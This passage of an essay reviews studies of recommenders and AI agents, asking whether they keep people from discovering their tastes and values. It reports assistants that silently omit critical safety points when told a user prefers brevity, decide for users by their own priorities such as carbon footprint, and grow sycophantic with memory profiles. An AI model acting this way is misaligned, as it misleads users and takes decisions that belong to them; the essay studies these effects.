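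Aridor and colleagues attribute the shift to the amount of data a recommender needs. It has plenty of data on who likes a hit but much less on who likes a moderately popular film, so it recommends the hit when its predictions are uncertain. A better system needs less data to match the moderately popular film with the people who would enjoy it. By this account, the improvement reduces popularity bias by using known preferences more accurately. A viewer who watches only crime dramas might get five lesser-known crime dramas in place of the one everybody is watching. Viewing across Netflix would become less concentrated, but she would not find out whether she likes musicals.

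Concentration doesn't measure how widely each person watches, because it is calculated from everybody's viewing combined. Suppose there are four genres and four viewers who watch equal amounts. If each viewer watches only one genre, different from the others', every genre gets a quarter of the viewing and the index is 0.25. If each viewer instead divides her time equally among the four genres, the index is still 0.25. Yet the viewers in the first case may know very little about their tastes outside one genre, while those in the second have tried all four.

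The rise in the number of titles per person is more relevant to premise 2, and it suggests that the improved recommender led people to try slightly more. The share of titles that people rated positively fell a little, as did the share they watched for at least half an hour. Both declines would fit with people trying more things they weren't sure about, or with people filling spare evenings with mediocre programmes. Aridor and colleagues' interpretation is closer to the second. Both groups had a highly personalized recommender throughout, so the experiment shows the effect of improving a recommender, not of having one.

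All the researchers who ran the experiment worked for Netflix at the time. Five of the six behind the choice model were employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor. Netflix has an obvious interest in evidence that its recommender spreads viewing more widely, and outsiders can't examine its viewing data, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong. Neither study measured whether anybody came to know their own taste better, and Zielnicki and colleagues explicitly decline to say how much users benefit.

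### What people learn from a recommendation

Premise 4 fails if recommendations themselves make up for lost trials. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* assumed that people can learn from a recommendation how much they would like an item. Two of its three authors later helped test this assumption in an experiment on real people, reported in *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022).

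MovieLens suits this test because it is non-commercial and doesn't show films. People use it to decide what to watch elsewhere, then return to rate what they have seen. The researchers invited 4,572 active users in spring 2021 and ran the experiment until the end of October. They analysed the 1,006 users who took part for at least a week and answered at least one survey.

For each person, the researchers took the 750 unseen films that MovieLens predicted she would like most. They went down the list three films at a time, randomly assigning one to a control set, one to a survey set and one to a recommendation set. MovieLens recommended films only from the recommendation set, asked her opinion of films from both the survey and recommendation sets, and did nothing with the control set. The three sets were equally promising at the start, so any later difference between them must come from how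 MovieLens treated them or from chance.

In each survey, people saw the titles and posters of ten films. For each film they hadn't seen, they said what rating they expected to give it and how sure they were. Because asking about a film also draws attention to it, the researchers compared the recommendation set with the survey set to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of being reminded that a film exists.

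People watched about 1.2% of the control films. Asking people about a film raised this rate by 0.2 percentage points, and recommending the film raised it by about 1.8 points more. Reminding people of a film therefore accounts for little of the effect of recommending it, which suggests that a recommendation also gives people information.

The effect on what people believed was much weaker. On average, a recommendation didn't make people noticeably surer how much they would like a film or bring their expected rating noticeably closer to MovieLens's prediction. It had more effect on people who had been unsure. But even for someone who began as unsure as possible, the estimates imply that a recommendation moved the expected rating only about 0.06 stars closer to the prediction and lowered uncertainty by only 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about a fifteenth of the distance between adjacent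 answers on the five-point scale people used to report their uncertainty.

These estimates may be too low, because the second survey asked people only about films they still hadn't watched. If a recommendation convinced someone to watch a film, that film dropped out of their comparison. Still, people learned very little about the remaining films just from having MovieLens recommend them.

Recommendations also prompted people to find out more about films. The chance that someone opened a film's page, with its trailer, cast and plot summary, rose from 1.2% to 5.7% after a recommendation, while merely asking people about the film had no effect. People who opened the page became surer by 0.055 on the same scale, and their expected rating moved about 0.19 stars towards the prediction. Aridor and colleagues didn't randomly assign page visits, so some of these people may have been changing their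 minds already. About 94% of recommendations led to no visit, so people usually didn't see the information on the page.

It isn't clear that moving towards the prediction counts as learning about oneself. Suppose MovieLens predicts 4 stars and a user raises her guess from 3 to 3.5. She knows her own taste better if she would in fact have given the film 4, but she has been misled if she would have given it 2. The researchers found that expected ratings matched later ratings on average, and that people who said they were unsure made bigger errors. But they could check this only for films that people went on to watch. As in the fruit game, someone who wrongly expects to dislike a film will probably never watch it, so her mistake doesn't appear in the comparison.

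The most useful result for premise 4 is that people were surer about an unseen film if they had already *watched* similar ones, but weren't detectably surer if MovieLens had *recommended* similar ones. The estimate for recommendations is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the one for watching. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because it sets a person's whole recorded viewing history against only the recommendations she got during the experiment, and neither part was randomized. But the difference makes sense. The folk listener may learn a little about a qawwali album from a recommendation, but by listening to it she also learns something about other qawwali albums.

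So the experiment gives some support to premise 4. Recommendations provide information, but they seem to be a poor substitute for trying things, and they may help mainly by persuading people to try. The participants were keen film fans who had each rated more than 100 films, so they may have had less to learn than most people. The experiment also used only films that MovieLens expected the person to like. The worry is mainly about things a system never mentions because it doesn't expect the person to like them, and the experiment didn't test how much people would learn from hearing about those.

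### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

A Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users tested something close to that by accident. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos for the platform telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. The platform promoted these videos to a random 10% of its users for about a week. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses 100,000 people from that group and 100,000 from the rest.

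The recommender scores each video for each user and shows them the highest-scoring ones. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a fixed amount to the reminder videos' scores for each user in the promoted group, until one of the videos appeared in that user's feed. A reminder video appeared in the feeds of 18.5% of the promoted group, compared with 2.3% of the control group, for whom the platform left the scores unchanged.

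The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. During that week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the promoted group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, then returned to normal. Viewing of live broadcasts, which the feed's recommender doesn't control, didn't change. Total use also didn't change among people who never opened the app at night, as we would expect if the reminders caused the increase.

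These figures are averages over the whole promoted group, most of whom never saw a reminder. For people who saw one because of the promotion, the researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93%. That percentage probably exaggerates the change in their habits, because it is relative to the average late-night use of all users, including the roughly one third of the sample who never used the app at night. The promotion could only affect people who were up between 1 and 5 a.m., and they probably already used the app at night more than average.

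Luo and colleagues explain the result by saying that the campaign corrected a mistake by the recommender. Suppose the system underestimates how much a user would enjoy celebrity videos. It rarely shows her any, so it gets too little evidence to correct its estimate. If updating the system takes a lot of resources, small signals are not enough to change its recommendations. The campaign gave some users a celebrity video that the system would normally have left out. When they watched it, the system got the missing evidence and began to recommend more videos of that kind. The researchers call this "forced exploration", although the platform only made the videos more likely to appear.

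This is the same trap as in the two-option illustration, except that here the recommender has the mistaken estimate and never tests it. The system's records would have shown a satisfied user with no interest in celebrities.

The system's recommendations after the campaign are the best evidence for this explanation. Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommendations that were for games was 3.9% higher in the promoted group than in the control group. The share for anime was 2.5% higher, and the share for books was 2.4% lower. These are relative differences, so games made up about 4.07% of recommendations instead of 3.92%. The categories that gained most tended to be those the system had often recommended to fans of celebrity videos before the experiment. The promotion had ended, so the system must have been treating these users differently because of what they had done.

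If the explanation is right, the system should change most for users whose taste for celebrities it hasn't yet learned. Luo and colleagues divided people into five groups by how many celebrity videos the system had been recommending to them, and report the largest increases in the second and third groups, at 1.1% and 1.7%. This fits the explanation, but none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, so the pattern may be due to chance.

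Even if the system learned something, the users may not have. One user in the promoted group may have followed celebrity news for years on another app. She already knew she liked it, and only the recommender's estimate was wrong. Another may have assumed that celebrity videos were silly, then watched one and found that she enjoyed it. A third may have had no particular interest at first and grown fond of the videos as the system showed her more. All three would watch more celebrity videos, and the system would update its estimates in the same way. But only the second user discovered a preference, while the third user's preference changed.

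The researchers also found that people in the promoted group watched a larger share of what the system recommended, in almost every category. They think the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. If they are right, this finding is more evidence about what the system knew, but it doesn't help show whether people could have said beforehand which videos they would enjoy.

The experiment supports premise 2 more than premise 3. It suggests that the platform had been withholding something that some users would readily have watched, and that its ordinary records gave it no reason to stop. Whether those users had missed a chance to learn about themselves depends on how many of them were like the second user. What they would have learned also matters. Someone who stays up until 4 a.m. watching videos has shown that they hold her attention, but she may wish the next morning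 that she had gone to bed. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the change was good for users.

The platform could have identified the first user by asking people beforehand how much they expected to enjoy celebrity videos. It could have roughly separated the other two using people's ratings of the videos they then saw. A newly discovered taste would probably show in the first rating, while a changing taste would show as ratings that climbed over several weeks.

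## When an AI agent makes the choice

Every recommender in these experiments left the final choice to the person, who could ignore a podcast or scroll past a video. An AI agent makes that choice for her. Suppose the folk listener asks an agent to buy her a concert ticket for Saturday, when there are twelve concerts in town, including one of qawwali. The agent buys a ticket for a folk singer. She enjoys the concert and learns how much she likes that singer, but she never finds out what else was on.

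If she had gone through the listings herself, she would have found out about the qawwali concert. She might have had to decide whether a seat near the stage was worth another £20, and trade-offs like that help preferences settle. She might even have picked the qawwali on a whim, which she can't do once she has handed over the choice. The agent loses information too. A service can record what she passes over when she picks from a list, but an agent that picks for her records mostly its own decisions.

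Delegation could also help her. A suggestion is easy to ignore, and MovieLens users ignored most of theirs. If an agent buys her a ticket for the qawwali, she will probably go. Whether delegation helps her therefore depends a lot on what agents choose.

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026). But far more people let AI help them choose than let it buy. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that agents placed only about one Black Friday order in 6,150.

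### Choosing between pages people already liked

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, ran two studies of what agents choose for people. The first used data from 1,000 American Facebook users who had shared their profiles with researchers between 2007 and 2012. The researchers randomly paired 100 pages that each user followed, such as Beyoncé and Grilling Out, and OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the page in each pair that the user should follow next. A generic agent had no information about the user, while a personalized agent had the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line description that GPT-4o had written from their status updates.

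The researchers measured how distinctive the picks were by how few people followed those pages. In their data, 12,353 users followed Eminem and 69 followed Edith Piaf, so an agent that picked Piaf scored higher than one that picked Eminem. They measured individual diversity by the entropy of the picks across categories such as music and sport, and separately by how much the pages differed in the personalities of their followers. For a baseline, they picked one page from each pair at random.

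Both agents favoured popular pages. Distinctiveness was 0.21 standard deviations below the baseline with the generic agent and 0.08 below it with the personalized one. (By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.) The personalized agent narrowed people's choices across categories by 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the generic agent. On the personality measure, the personalized agent narrowed choices by 0.09, while the generic agent broadened them by 0.12.

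The random baseline makes the narrowing hard to interpret. Suppose a user follows 60 music pages and 40 sports pages and likes music a little more. Random picks would be about 60% music. If she chose for herself and took the music page whenever a pair had one of each, about 84% of her picks would be music, and the entropy of her picks would fall from 0.97 bits to 0.63 with no AI involved. Almost anyone who chooses by preference will look narrow compared with random picks. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline doesn't reconstruct how users decided. Without knowing what users would have picked, we can't tell from this study whether the agents narrowed their choices or chose what users would have chosen anyway.

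Also, each user already followed every page on offer. As with the ice cream, an agent could drop only things the user knew about, so the study provides little evidence about whether agents keep people from finding new things.

### Agents compared with the people they choose for

The second study has a much better baseline because it compares agents with people. The researchers asked 348 participants to fill a watchlist of films, a basket of books and a playlist of podcasts, choosing at least ten items from a list of 150 each time. Participants made 12,097 choices. They had also uploaded their ChatGPT histories, and one OpenAI model used what they had typed to write a 20-line description of each person. Another, GPT-5-mini, then acted as the agent, picking as many items from each list as the person had.

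Distinctiveness again meant choosing less popular items. For books, the researchers measured popularity by the number of ratings on the review site Goodreads. This time, the second measure of diversity was how much the descriptions of the chosen items differed in meaning. The researchers also varied what information the agent had and whether it picked everything at once or one item at a time. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far each agent's picks differed from people's own.

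| What the agent had to go on | How it picked | Distinctiveness | Spread across categories | Variety of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All at once | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Nothing | One at a time | −2.44 | −0.80 | −0.15 |
| Description of the person | All at once | +0.74 | −0.02* | −0.18 |
| Description of the person | One at a time | +0.57 | −0.16 | −0.42 |
| The person's own picks | All at once | −0.20 | −0.04* | −0.29 |
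| The person's own picks | One at a time | +0.49 | −1.58 | −1.04 |
| Description and picks | All at once | +0.69 | −0.02* | +0.03* |
| Description and picks | One at a time | +0.71 | −0.83 | −0.65 |

\* Not statistically significant.

In the main comparison, agents picked everything at once, with either no information about the person (the generic agent) or a description of them (the personalized agent). The generic agent's choices were far more popular than people's own, but also more varied. The personalized agent's choices were less popular than people's own, about as evenly spread across categories, and only slightly less varied in content. This is a mild effect, and the shift toward less popular items runs against Matz and colleagues' warning that agents threaten to flatten human experience.

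The gain in distinctiveness could even help people discover what they like. People filling a watchlist may stick to titles they recognize, while the agent had a description of all 150 films. If it picks an obscure film that suits someone, she gets to try something she would have passed over. However, if a thousand agents picked the same obscure film for a thousand people, the measure would still count every pick as distinctive.

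The study also tested a system that only suggests. It randomly assigned people to see the lists in random order, in ChatGPT's order for a general audience, or in ChatGPT's order for that particular person before they chose. The order had no detectable effect on how varied people's choices were. The personalized order made choices slightly less distinctive, because people who saw it picked somewhat more popular items than people who saw the random one. So rearranging the options made very little difference when people kept the final choice. But a patient person can look through 150 titles, and nobody looks through the whole catalogue of a streaming service. In Spotify's podcast experiment, changing ten suggestions was enough to narrow what people played.

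Most of the personalized agents also failed to match how adventurous each person was. People who had chosen an unusually varied list were generally no more likely to get a varied list from their agent. The main exception was the agent that was given the person's own picks and chose the whole list at once. An agent can therefore match the average variety of people's own lists while giving cautious people more variety than they want and curious people less.

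Neither study had participants watch the films or listen to the podcasts that the agents chose, so the researchers couldn't measure whether anyone learned more or less about their own taste. The human choices were also only lists. People can put a long documentary on an imaginary watchlist without ever watching it, and they may well watch a narrower range of films than they say they will. If so, the study overstates how much variety an agent would take away.

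### Picking one thing at a time

The largest narrowing came from agents that were given a person's own picks and chose one item at a time. Their spread across categories was 1.58 standard deviations below the person's own. Agents that had the same information but picked everything at once showed no detectable narrowing.

In the one-at-a-time version, the researchers added each of the agent's picks to the record it used for the next one, so the agent treated its own choices as evidence of the person's taste. Suppose someone has picked five dramas, four comedies and three documentaries, and an agent has to choose twelve more films. If it picks all twelve together, it can keep roughly the same proportions. If it picks one at a time and always chooses the most likely category, it will pick a drama every time, because each pick makes drama look even more likely.

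This is a feedback loop with a single user. It is closer to how people would use a real agent, which would pick one film tonight and another tomorrow. It is also a cruder version of the trap in the assistive bandit, because this agent can be misled without repeated requests.

The loop can't be the whole explanation, though. The generic agent had no record of its earlier picks, yet its spread also fell sharply when it picked one item at a time, from 0.29 above people's own to 0.80 below. An agent that can't see that it has already chosen four thrillers has no reason to avoid a fifth. The comparison with people is also unequal, because participants filled each list in one sitting and could revise it before submitting it. They might have repeated themselves more too if they had picked one film every Friday for three months.

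Matz and colleagues conclude that picking one at a time also makes choices less distinctive. Their results support this for the generic agent and for the agent that had only a description. But for the agent that had the person's own picks, distinctiveness rose from 0.20 below that of people's own choices to 0.49 above it. That agent seems to have focused further on one part of the person's taste, where it found less popular things. A folk listener with such an agent might hear many wonderful, little-known folk singers but no qawwali.

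Both studies used OpenAI models that newer models now outperform. A more capable agent might account for people's liking for variety, or it might just be better at predicting their most likely next choice.

### How few options an agent considers

In principle, an agent could look at far more options than a person has the patience for. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents do this in a simulated market, where customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted particular items, such as a plate of flautas, and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent had to find the business that offered all of these at the lowest price.

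When the researchers increased the number of search results from three to 100, most models still contacted only a small fraction of the businesses. The exception, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, contacted every business it was shown, but its customers did no better as a result. In the restaurant market, total customer benefit was lower with 100 results than with three, by 4.3% when GPT-4o was the agent, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning), and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Depending on the model and the market, agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and they rarely took the third.

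These were 2025 models in an artificial market, and the study had no human shoppers for comparison, though people don't phone 100 restaurants either. The simulated customers also knew exactly what they wanted, so a hasty agent could lose them money but couldn't stop them from discovering a new preference. A real customer who reads eight menus in search of flautas sees dozens of dishes she wasn't looking for, and one of them may turn out to be her favourite. If her agent reads the menus and tells her only that it ordered the flautas, she misses the chance to find that dish.

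An agent's options can be few even before it contacts anyone. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to name up to five brands in each of five categories, and repeated each request 40 times. Every list for cordless drills consisted of DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi. The models never named Craftsman, a well-known American tool brand, and never named L.L.Bean when asked for hiking jackets.

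The researchers found little sign that the models simply favoured the best-known brands, using a standard marketing measure of brand salience. This seems to conflict with the Facebook and watchlist studies, where generic agents chose popular things. But brands that people searched for more often on Google did tend to be more prominent in the lists, with a correlation of 0.63. Search frequency is also a kind of popularity, so the findings may differ mostly because the studies measured popularity differently.

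Omitted brands reappeared in some lists when the request described the shopper, such as a teacher who took students on field trips and wanted a tough, affordable jacket. Across 20 such descriptions, L.L.Bean appeared in 5.4% of the lists, and Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of the lists for similar requests about drills. When Malthouse and colleagues used language from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 88.5% and 81.3%.

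So the models had information about both brands and produced it if the request contained the right cues. But someone who is still working out what she wants is the person least able to supply those cues. A shopper who can quote L.L.Bean's marketing already knows the brand. An assistant may tell the folk listener about qawwali if she asks for Sufi devotional singing, but not if she asks for good music.

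The study probably makes the models look narrower than a shopping agent would be in practice. The researchers capped the lists at five brands and turned off web search, which an agent would normally use. They chose Craftsman and L.L.Bean because the models had left them out, so the two brands aren't typical. Few people could name more than five brands of drill themselves.

### What "keep it brief" leaves out

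A person who hasn't compared the options could still learn about them if the assistant told her what it had considered. But many assistants save notes about their users, including how much they want to be told, and apply those notes to every later conversation. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested what happens when an assistant's memory includes the line "Prefers short, simple answers".

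Five inexpensive models answered 100 everyday questions on topics such as health, money and safety. Each question had two or three critical points, meaning information that could change the user's decision or protect her. In one question, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain, and she needs to hear about carbon monoxide. Two other models graded each answer, and Cahyono counted a point as missing only if both agreed that it was.

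| Model | Answers missing a critical point, without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

With the note, 78% to 96% of the answers that omitted a critical point gave no sign that anything was missing. The user couldn't have noticed the gap by checking the answer's claims, because all of them might be true.

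The note also led some assistants to decide for the user instead of advising them. Twenty of the questions depended on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. Without the note, the models picked an option and didn't explain the trade-off in at most 3% of answers. With it, Gemini did so in 38%, DeepSeek in 33%, Haiku in 15%, GLM in 10% and Luna in 3%. When a parent of two young children asked whether to fly to Edinburgh or take the train, Gemini told them to take the train, partly to reduce their carbon footprint. The parent had asked for short answers, but had never said how much their carbon footprint mattered to them.

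These users arguably got what they had asked for, since most of the loss comes from answers being shorter. Across all five models, notes that the user wanted brevity or was easily overwhelmed made answers 14 percentage points more likely to miss a critical point, but only 3 points more likely when Cahyono compared answers of the same length. But someone who says "keep it brief" while planning a dinner probably isn't thinking about generators, and a short answer can still include important information. With the note, Gemini answered the generator question in 23 words and still said to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house.

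Cahyono tried two remedies on users whose notes described them as anxious and fond of brevity, and who also asked for a simple answer. Instructing the models to keep important information and say when they left out details cut silent omissions to between 2% and 8% of answers, but did not restore most of the missing information. Withholding the notes until the model had listed what the user had to know worked better. For Gemini, this reduced the share of answers missing a critical point from 68% to 44%, while the instruction reduced it to 58%.

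The study doesn't show that anyone would make worse decisions. When another model played the user, it made a harmful or uninformed plan 20% of the time without the note and 22% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. That model could fill the gaps with its existing knowledge, which a person might not be able to do. AI models also wrote and checked the questions, and no subject experts reviewed them.

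Optional items, Cahyono's term for accurate extras that a user can safely do without, matter more than critical points for discovering one's tastes. "There is also a qawwali concert on Saturday" would be one. Notes about brevity or anxiety cut the share of optional items that Gemini included from 45% to 23%, and Haiku's share from 58% to 41%. All five models cut optional items proportionally more than critical ones, which is sensible if the aim is to keep people safe. None of the questions was about finding new music or food, but if assistants treat those subjects the same way, a note unrelated to music could keep the folk listener from hearing about the concert.

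## Whether values are learned the way tastes are

If the folk listener never hears about the concert, she loses one evening. People could lose far more if assistants kept them from finding out what they care about in their work, relationships and moral commitments.

Suppose an accountant wants to leave her firm and asks an assistant which jobs to apply for. The assistant has her calendar, her email and four years of their conversations, which show that she is careful, works well alone and dislikes meetings. It suggests jobs in financial analysis but not teaching, which she has never tried and might have come to care about more than anything in her present work.

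Careers are much harder to sample than songs. The accountant might need a year in a classroom to know whether teaching mattered to her. The folk listener needed more than ten further evenings to make a trial of qawwali worthwhile, and at the same odds, the accountant needs more than ten further working years to make her trial worthwhile. She has about thirty, but a colleague of 58 doesn't have enough. People run few trials like this even without an assistant, so there are fewer for an assistant to prevent, but each one matters more.

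Values also differ from tastes in what a person has to learn about them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in treating values as goals that apply across situations and differ in importance. The accountant already knows that she values both security and helping people, but she may not know how much salary she would give up to help people more.

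Her record reveals little about what she values. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. Four years of punctual reports are good evidence of what she does to meet a deadline. But she may be punctual because she takes pride in it or because she can't afford to lose her job, and the reports would look the same either way.

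### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for learning values by trial in the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people should be free to conduct "different experiments of living", because the worth of a way of life has to be proved in practice. People also differ, so a life that suits one person may stifle another. Mill argued that people can't get shoes that fit unless the shoes are made to measure or there is a whole warehouse to choose from, and that finding a life that fits is harder still.

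Mill mainly criticised custom. He describes people who ask what is usual for someone of their station, until it no longer occurs to them to want anything else. The accountant's assistant relies on what is usual for *her*, which is better because it takes account of her individuality. But her habits may be as poor a guide to what she values as her neighbours' habits are, if she became an accountant by chance at 21 and has never tried anything else.

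Mill also argues that people exercise judgement, and even moral preference, only when they choose, and that these abilities weaken without use, as muscles do. On this view, the accountant loses something by handing over the decision, even if the assistant finds her the perfect job. This goes beyond the four premises, which concern what people know about their values rather than how well they choose. Mill gives no evidence that practice at choosing a career makes anyone better at it, and most people get very little practice.

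Mill's own life is a better example of discovery. His father brought him up to devote himself to social reform. At 20 he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about, and realised that he would not. He fell into a long depression. Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover, and he came to value feeling and the inner life much more. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), interprets the crisis as a test that his father's idea of a good life failed. Mill probably could not have learned this from argument alone, since he had known the arguments since childhood. But this is one case without a control group, and a depressed person may find every goal empty, including good ones.

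Mill says it would be absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before, so people can learn from each other's experiments. Homogenization is therefore more serious for values than for music, because a listener can sample a hundred styles herself, but the accountant will have only a few careers and must learn about the rest by watching other people. If assistants steer a thousand accountants like her into financial analysis, she is less likely to meet one who became a teacher.

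### Wanting what is within reach

The philosopher Jon Elster gives a different reason to distrust a record of past choices. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In what Elster calls adaptive preference, a person stops wanting what she can't have, through a process she isn't aware of. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to be content and from learning by experience.

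One way to tell an adaptive preference from a learned one is to make the missing option available. Suppose the accountant once wanted to teach, couldn't afford the training, and gradually lost interest. If a scholarship appears, her interest may return. If she had instead taught for a year and hated it, the scholarship would probably make no difference. In both cases her record looks the same, because she never opens advertisements for teaching jobs. An assistant that treats this as lack of interest won't mention the scholarship, so she never finds out whether it would change her mind.

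Elster's argument covers fewer cases than it first seems to. Unlike the fox, who can see the grapes, the folk listener has never heard of qawwali, so she can't have talked herself out of wanting it. An assistant that hides an option from someone who doesn't know about it leaves her ignorant, which is a different problem. The argument applies better to people whose poverty, family or schooling has already taught them not to want something, and whose assistant then treats their resignation as a preference. Even when a wish revives, it may not be reliable. Elster also describes people who want things *because* they are out of reach, and the accountant might lose her renewed interest in teaching as soon as she had a place on the course.

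### Values from reasons and from other people

People don't need to try cruelty to learn that it is wrong. The accountant might refuse a job at a tobacco company because of an argument about the harm the company does, or stay near her ageing parents because her family and her church taught her to. If people get most of their values from reasoning or from a community, premise 1 is much weaker for values than for music, and people lose little when they miss a chance to try something.

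This is convincing for many moral commitments but less so for work. The accountant can be persuaded by reasoning that education matters and still not know whether she would find it worthwhile to spend every morning with thirty teenagers. And even when people don't learn a value by trial, an assistant can affect it by influencing which reasons they hear and whom they ask.

Someone who is reasoning about what matters needs to hear when she may be wrong. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots become more agreeable when they know more about a user. They collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American college students, who averaged 90 queries each. They gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as agreeable if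 it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

Without any information about the user, the share of agreeable answers ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Adding a short memory profile summarizing the student's conversations raised the share by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Adding the conversations themselves raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profile, may matter more than the information about the user. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either, so memory doesn't have to make a chatbot more agreeable. All five models are now old, and the study measured their answers without testing whether anyone's values changed.

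*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) found, in an experiment with 1,000 participants, that people preferred assistants that shared their opinions and rated them as more trustworthy, competent and persuasive. If the accountant believes that a sensible person never gives up a good salary, she may trust an assistant more for agreeing with her, and never hear the case against that belief.

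Assistants might also change how readily people turn to one another. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version kept no information between sessions, one remembered earlier conversations, and one had a profile from a survey. Personalization had no detectable effect on how close people felt to the chatbot or on their general confidence in themselves. But people whose chatbot kept no information or remembered earlier conversations became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot had the survey profile stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts as before.

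Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show that the chatbots caused the decline. The researchers also measured how comfortable people said they felt, not whom they went on to ask. If the effect is real and lasts, it matters most for values that people learn from a community. A chatbot can give the accountant an argument for teaching, but she probably needs her aunt, who taught for thirty years, to tell her how the job affected her evenings and why she stayed.

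### When the choice changes the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a problem for the idea of discovering values by trial. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses experiences that teach a person something she couldn't have learned any other way and also change what she cares about. Her main example is having a child. Before becoming a parent, a person can't know what it will be like for her, and afterwards she judges it by values that parenthood helped to produce.

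Suppose the accountant would now rate her present career 7 out of 10 and teaching 5, but after five years as a teacher would rate accountancy 4 and teaching 8. She would be glad she had changed careers, but if she had stayed, she would have been glad of that too. The 8 and the 7 don't show that teaching is better, because she would be judging by different standards. As an accountant, she cares most about having her evenings free, but as a teacher she would care most about her pupils. If that is what would happen, teaching would have given her a new value rather than helped her discover one she already had.

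So an assistant that keeps her in finance favours the person she is now over the one she might become, as Charlie's therapy chatbot did when it held him to his earlier wishes, but it may not be hiding a fact about her. Paul suggests that people facing this choice should ask whether they want to find out what the new life is like and who they would become. An assistant can take that wish into account only if she expresses it, because a record of what she has enjoyed doesn't show it.

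A common reply to Paul is that people can learn from those who have already made the choice. An assistant could tell the accountant how many former accountants are still teaching after five years and how satisfied they are. This would be very useful, but some of them may be satisfied because they have adapted to a life they can't easily leave, as Elster would point out. It also matters how transformative the choice is. Unlike someone deciding whether to become a parent, the accountant can try out her choice by spending a week in a school before she resigns.

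### If values are made rather than found

If people construct their values, there may be no fact yet about whether the accountant cares more about security or about helping people. She settles that as she decides. An assistant then can't hide the answer from her, but it can help shape it. The worry becomes who else helps form her values, and whether she knows they are doing so. Her partner and friends have always helped form them. An assistant differs from them because a company designs it and it may be having a similar conversation with millions of other people.

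Rahman and colleagues found that an assistant can influence people's priorities even when it has been told not to recommend anything or argue for any value. They asked 200 American adults to give written advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where one's partner wants to live. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. After each dilemma, participants rated from 1 to 6 how much they resembled people with various values.

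The researchers combined the ratings into a measure of personal focus:

personal focus = (4 × OC + 3 × SE) / 7 − (5 × CO + 5 × ST) / 10

OC is openness to change, SE is self-enhancement (such as achievement and power), CO is conservation (such as security and tradition) and ST is self-transcendence (such as caring for others). Each score is a person's average rating for that group of values minus her average rating for all the values. Someone with scores of 0.4, −0.6, −0.2 and 0.4, in that order, has a personal focus of −0.13, so she puts slightly more weight on her ties to others than on her own interests.

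Talking to a chatbot raised personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points compared with reading the summary, depending on the model, mostly by making self-enhancement more important. A shift of 0.37 would move the person in the example from below zero to 0.24. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

This is a modest effect, and it faded within a session that typically lasted half an hour. The conversation may not have been the only cause, because the chatbots could raise new points, while the summary only restated those already in the dilemma. Talking to a person might have had the same effect. People's broader priorities usually change over years. But if the accountant accepts a job just after such a conversation, a brief shift could have a lasting result. And if she had no settled priorities beforehand, nobody can say whether the chatbot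 distorted her priorities or helped her work them out.

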